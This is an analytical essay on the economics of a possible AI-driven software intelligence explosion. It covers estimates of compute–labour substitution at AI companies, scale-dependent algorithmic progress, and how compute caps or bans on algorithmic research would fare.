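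In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) consider the middle case, taking σ as 1 and compute's share as about two thirds. Even then, doubling the number of researchers raises research effort by only 26 per cent, and the returns to research fall to about a third of their former value. The article's estimate of 1.89 for language models would fall to about 0.63.

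### Estimates from four companies

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The data covered headcounts, wages, chip rental prices and training compute, with many gaps filled using job advertisements and guesswork. They then measured how the ratio of research compute to staff changed as wages rose relative to the price of compute.

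The baseline estimate of σ is 2.58, which implies that compute and labour are strong substitutes. As compute became much cheaper relative to wages, the companies bought so much more of it per employee that its share of their spending rose.

In a second version, Whitfill and Wu replace research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can afford. This number is x·K/T, where T is the company's training compute and x allows for learning from smaller runs. If experiments at a thousandth of full size are informative enough, x is 1,000. The estimate of σ is then −0.10. In theory σ can't be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that additional researchers are useless without additional experiments. The result reverses because near-frontier experiments became more expensive relative to wages, as training runs grew faster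 than compute got cheaper. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute, as they would if researchers couldn't replace experiments.

| Sample or method | σ with research compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
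| Adjusting for other causes of wage changes | 2.77 | 0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results of all these checks as qualitatively similar, but changing how they calculated compute prices moved the baseline estimate below 1. With a standard error of 0.10, that estimate is too imprecise to show whether the inputs are substitutes or complements.

The second version has a more serious weakness. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company and year, based on a report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Using the wrong fraction would do little harm if the true fraction were constant, but it would if the fraction changed over time. The second version also depends on how many near-frontier experiments a company can run, and the assumption makes that number the same for every company and year. Training compute then appears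 on both sides of the regression, which probably explains much of its close fit (the regression accounts for 98 per cent of the variation). Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate "could be badly wrong".

There is also a statistical reason to doubt the baseline. Adding training compute to the regression lowered σ from 2.58 to about zero, but it should not have changed σ if the amount of research compute were the right input. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), a later paper that Whitfill and Wu wrote with other economists, calls Whitfill and Wu's earlier findings inconclusive.

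An experiment would give better evidence. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies give teams random amounts of labour and compute, perhaps using AI labour to save money. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

### Have experiments become scarcer?

The historical record gives one reason to doubt that algorithmic progress needs near-frontier experiments. The largest training runs have grown faster than the total supply of AI compute, so there is enough compute for fewer full-size runs than before. If those runs were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and it apparently did not. Cunningham and colleagues cite growth of about 3.3-fold a year in the world's AI chips, compared with the 4.1-fold a year for training runs mentioned earlier. If both rates held for ten years,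 the number of full-size runs that all the chips could support would fall by about 90 per cent.

The reply is that useful experiments can be much smaller than the final run and still grow with it. A company that spends half as much compute on experiments as on its final run can do 500 experiments at 0.1 per cent of full scale, whether the final run costs $1 million or $100 million. The number of experiments falls only if final runs take a growing share of the company's compute. That may have happened, but there is little public data from before 2024.

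The objection is effective against the claim that researchers need a steady number of full-size runs, but much weaker against the claim that they need experiments at a constant fraction of full size. It also assumes that discovery did not slow. The historical record can't establish this, because growing budgets alone can raise measured efficiency.

If hardware stopped growing, final runs and experiments would stop growing too, and the number of near-frontier experiments would stay constant. Better algorithms would not change this, because they make experiments and final runs more efficient by the same factor. AI researchers would then have to learn more from each experiment or extrapolate from smaller ones, which means raising x. Whitfill and Wu treat x as fixed, but if AI researchers could keep raising it, by tuning small models better or choosing more informative tests, a low σ alone would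 not stop the acceleration.

### Algorithms that need training compute to work

Even if researchers didn't need to run experiments, they might need more compute to benefit from their ideas. Epoch AI noted in February 2026 that models of a software explosion included research effort, and sometimes compute for experiments, but it knew of none that included growing training compute as a source of software progress.

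Cunningham and colleagues sketch such a model in an appendix. The usual assumption is that capability C is the product of algorithmic efficiency A and training compute T, so better algorithms always help. Their alternative, which they present as an extreme case, is

C = min(A, T) · T

If training compute T is 100, raising the level of algorithms A from 10 to 100 raises capability C from 1,000 to 10,000. Capability can't exceed T², so raising A further to 1,000 has no effect until training compute grows. If T then rises to 1,000, capability rises to 1,000,000. An analyst who measures algorithms as C/T will then record a tenfold improvement, although nobody has discovered anything new.

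Scaling experiments don't show a limit this strict. An innovation that steepens the loss curve has a limited multiplier at a fixed budget, but the next innovation can add to it. In the earlier example, raising the exponent from 0.10 to 0.11 was worth a factor of 5.3 at 10^26 FLOP for a method that started level at 10^18. A later method that raises the exponent from 0.11 to 0.12, also starting level at 10^18, is worth another factor of 4.6. A laboratory with a fixed budget of 10^26 FLOP would gain from both, and would miss only the further gains from applying them to ever larger runs. The forecast therefore depends on how many such methods remain and how quickly AI researchers could find them.

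Cunningham and colleagues also suggest why the past may be a poor guide. Researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they expected compute to keep growing. They had little incentive to look for methods that only a much richer laboratory could use, and no way to test them. If compute stopped growing, researchers, or AI systems doing the research, could look for better ways to use small training runs, as academic groups already do to some extent. Economists call this directed technical change. The argument is plausible, but it shows only that people had a reason to search elsewhere, not how much they would find there.

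Scale-dependence also affects the paper's main calculation, which uses Epoch AI's index of model capabilities. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each additional point on the index made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Anthropic's staff reported that Claude Mythos Preview, one of the company's 2026 models, made them four times as productive. That is about 9 per cent for each of the 16 index points gained since early 2025. The researchers think the fourfold figure is probably too high, but they also expect the gain per point to be rising.

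The 15 per cent threshold is based on the assumption that algorithms improve 3-fold a year and research inputs grow just as fast. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a small-scale rate of 1.5-fold a year from Gundlach and colleagues' experiments. If that rate applied when compute is fixed, the same formula would give a threshold of roughly 40 per cent.

### Efficiency and capability

Tadepalli separates two ways better AI could speed up research. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much research it produces per unit of compute on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need humans limit overall progress. Improving only capability spreads a fixed stock of chips over more tasks, so each task gets less compute. An explosion requires both to improve fast enough, and the slower one determines its speed.

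Tadepalli estimates capability from METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that a model completes half the time. He estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the research work that AI could not yet do. He counts only the 46 per cent of the horizon's growth that an earlier study attributes to software. His resulting estimate of returns is 3.45, well above the threshold of 1, but the 95 per cent interval of 0.60 to 8.22 includes values below that threshold.

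Efficiency is closer to the threshold, with returns of 1.07 and an interval of 0.45 to 2.52. When Tadepalli drew all the inputs at random from their plausible ranges, an explosion followed in 49 per cent of cases. He says this is not a probability, because the ranges span only the published evidence. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 per cent of cases, and uncertainty about its growth rate mattered more than uncertainty about all the other inputs combined.

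That growth rate comes from pooling four estimates. Three of them lead to very different conclusions when used alone.

| Basis for efficiency growth | Growth a year | Returns |
|---|---|---|
| Price of running open models at a fixed score on graduate-level science questions | 3.2-fold | 1.36 |
| Pretraining compute for a fixed loss, from historical records | 2.7-fold | 1.15 |
| Only the scale-invariant innovations measured by Gundlach and colleagues | 1.09-fold | 0.10 |
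| Tadepalli's pooled estimate | 2.5-fold | 1.07 |

If only scale-invariant innovations counted, efficiency would fall far short of the threshold. Their growth rate is also well below the range from which Tadepalli draws. He has good reason to prefer the first row, since the number of AI researchers depends on how much compute models need to run, not how much they need to train. But growth in training compute may also have contributed to the figure in that row. Developers can improve a small model by training it longer or having it learn from a larger one, and both become easier as compute grows. With fixed hardware, the compute needed to run models might fall more slowly than it has so far.

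Tadepalli's model includes only the compute used to run AI researchers, not the compute for experiments or training. Including these would make an explosion less likely, but we can't tell from his result whether either would prevent one. He also leaves out the full automation of research and an explosion driven by AI with better judgement than any person about what to investigate, so the model could miss ways for an explosion to happen.

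### Slower in the past, perhaps different in the future

Many earlier forecasts assumed software progress of 3-fold a year, whereas Epoch AI's best guess is 10-fold. Since the returns to research are a ratio of growth rates, that change alone would roughly double them. But if growing training compute produced much of the progress, earlier forecasts attributed too much of it to research effort, and the returns should be lower. Anson Ho, who wrote Epoch AI's analysis, now considers an explosion less likely than before, though he still puts the chance of something as extreme as a 100,000-fold software gain in one year at about 15 per cent.

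Ho's main reason for doubt is that if large gains were available without more compute, researchers would probably have found them already. He also says AI researchers might succeed by finding methods that scale very well but look poor in small tests, or by finding many scale-invariant ones. They might also improve the training data, for instance by building better tasks for reinforcement learning. The evidence for a training-compute bottleneck comes mostly from architectures, and it may not apply to data.

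Forethought's estimate that efficiency at fixed compute doubled every 13 months, instead of every 7, is for a budget fixed at 10^18 FLOP. It seems to support a slower forecast, but scale-dependent innovations give larger gains at larger budgets. Gundlach and colleagues' curves, extended to about 4×10^24 FLOP, give the full 22,000-fold gain. A developer with that much compute in every year from 2012 to 2023 would have gained about 2.5-fold a year on average without any growth in hardware. Most of the gain would have come in a few jumps, the largest when the Transformer replaced the LSTM. This calculation relies on a long extrapolation, and a few discoveries are a poor basis for predicting the next. It does show that fixing compute at a high level would not necessarily have slowed progress as much as fixing it at a low one.

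The size of the fixed compute stock therefore matters as much as the fact that it is fixed. If researchers found an innovation whose multiplier grew with compute as fast as the Transformer's over the LSTM, that multiplier would be 13 times larger at 10^26 FLOP than at 10^22 FLOP.

Forethought takes this further by imagining a pool of possible methods for each level of compute, which researchers can explore only once they have that much compute. If an explosion started when training runs had reached 10^32 FLOP, researchers might find many methods that are unavailable at 10^27. On this view, learning that past progress depended on scale should make forecasters less confident that the future will resemble the past, and could raise their estimate of an explosion's likelihood. Forethought adds two analogies: human brains are largely scaled-up primate brains but can do things no other primate's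 can, and organising 10,000 people well probably brings larger gains than organising ten.

This second argument is much more speculative than the first, because nobody has evidence about what the larger pools contain. They could just as easily contain fewer useful methods. A forecaster with no view on this should widen the range of possible outcomes without moving its centre very far.

Better algorithms might also make some of these methods usable at fixed compute. For example, reinforcement learning works poorly on a model that almost never succeeds, but a better pretraining method can raise the success rate without a larger run. If a method's usefulness depends on how capable the model already is, software progress can partly replace the increases in compute that were needed in the past, but if it depends on the physical size of the run, only more chips will help. Researchers have mostly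 measured how multipliers vary with compute, so they can't yet tell whether a method depends on capability or run size.

### Caps on training compute and bans on research

Some proposals for slowing AI would limit the size of training runs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, discussed by Forethought, recommends a maximum of 10^24 FLOP. It assumes that the compute needed for a given capability falls 3-fold a year, so a cap alone would soon stop working. It therefore also recommends restricting research on algorithms, though it acknowledges that this would normally be a bad idea.

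If the 3-fold rate partly reflects growing compute, a compute cap would remain effective for longer and the case for restricting research would be weaker. The table shows how long a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today would take to come within a cap of 10^24 FLOP.

| Assumed progress under the cap | Years until the capability fits |
|---|---|
| 10-fold a year (Epoch AI's best guess, including data and later training) | 2 |
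| 3-fold a year (the proposal) | 4 |
| Doubling every 13 months (Forethought, at 10^18 FLOP) | 7 |
| 1.5-fold a year (small scale, cited by Cunningham and colleagues) | 11 |
| 2.6-fold in 11 years (scale-invariant innovations only) | 53 |

The longer times are probably too optimistic for a cap this high. The slow rates come from much smaller budgets or exclude scale-dependent innovations, but a new scale-dependent method could still bring a large gain at 10^24 FLOP. The cap would also give researchers a strong reason to look for methods that work below it. A limit on training compute wouldn't stop developers from letting capped models learn from larger ones trained earlier, or from having them reason for longer at run time. The evidence suggests that a cap would last longer than a constant 3-fold rate implies, but it is too weak to show how much longer.

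The opposite policy lets compute grow while slowing algorithmic progress. According to Forethought, the *AI 2040* proposal would do this, increasing training runs from 10^26 FLOP now to 10^32 in 2035. Forethought expects new methods to escape such restrictions, because even a clumsy implementation shows a large gain at large scale. At today's budgets, a badly built Transformer might still be 100 times as efficient as an LSTM, instead of 1,000 times. Larger budgets could also revive ideas that researchers have published and rejected. A method half as efficient as the existing one at 10^26 FLOP would be about 24 times as efficient at 10^32 if its relative efficiency grew as fast as that of the Transformer compared with the LSTM.

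That growth rate is exceptional, though. For the newer language-model methods compared earlier, the rate was at most 15 per cent per tenfold increase in compute. At 15 per cent, the same method would only just overtake the old one by 10^32 FLOP. A ban might also be easier to enforce on the largest runs, because few organisations could afford them and inspectors could check which methods they used. Forethought itself describes the evidence that such restrictions would fail as only moderate.

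Tadepalli proposes that regulators instead target the rate at which AI becomes cheaper to run. In his model, keeping the returns on efficiency at or below 1 rules out an explosion, however fast capability improves. Regulators would need to lower those returns by about 6 per cent at his central estimate, by 60 per cent at the top of his range, and not at all at the bottom.
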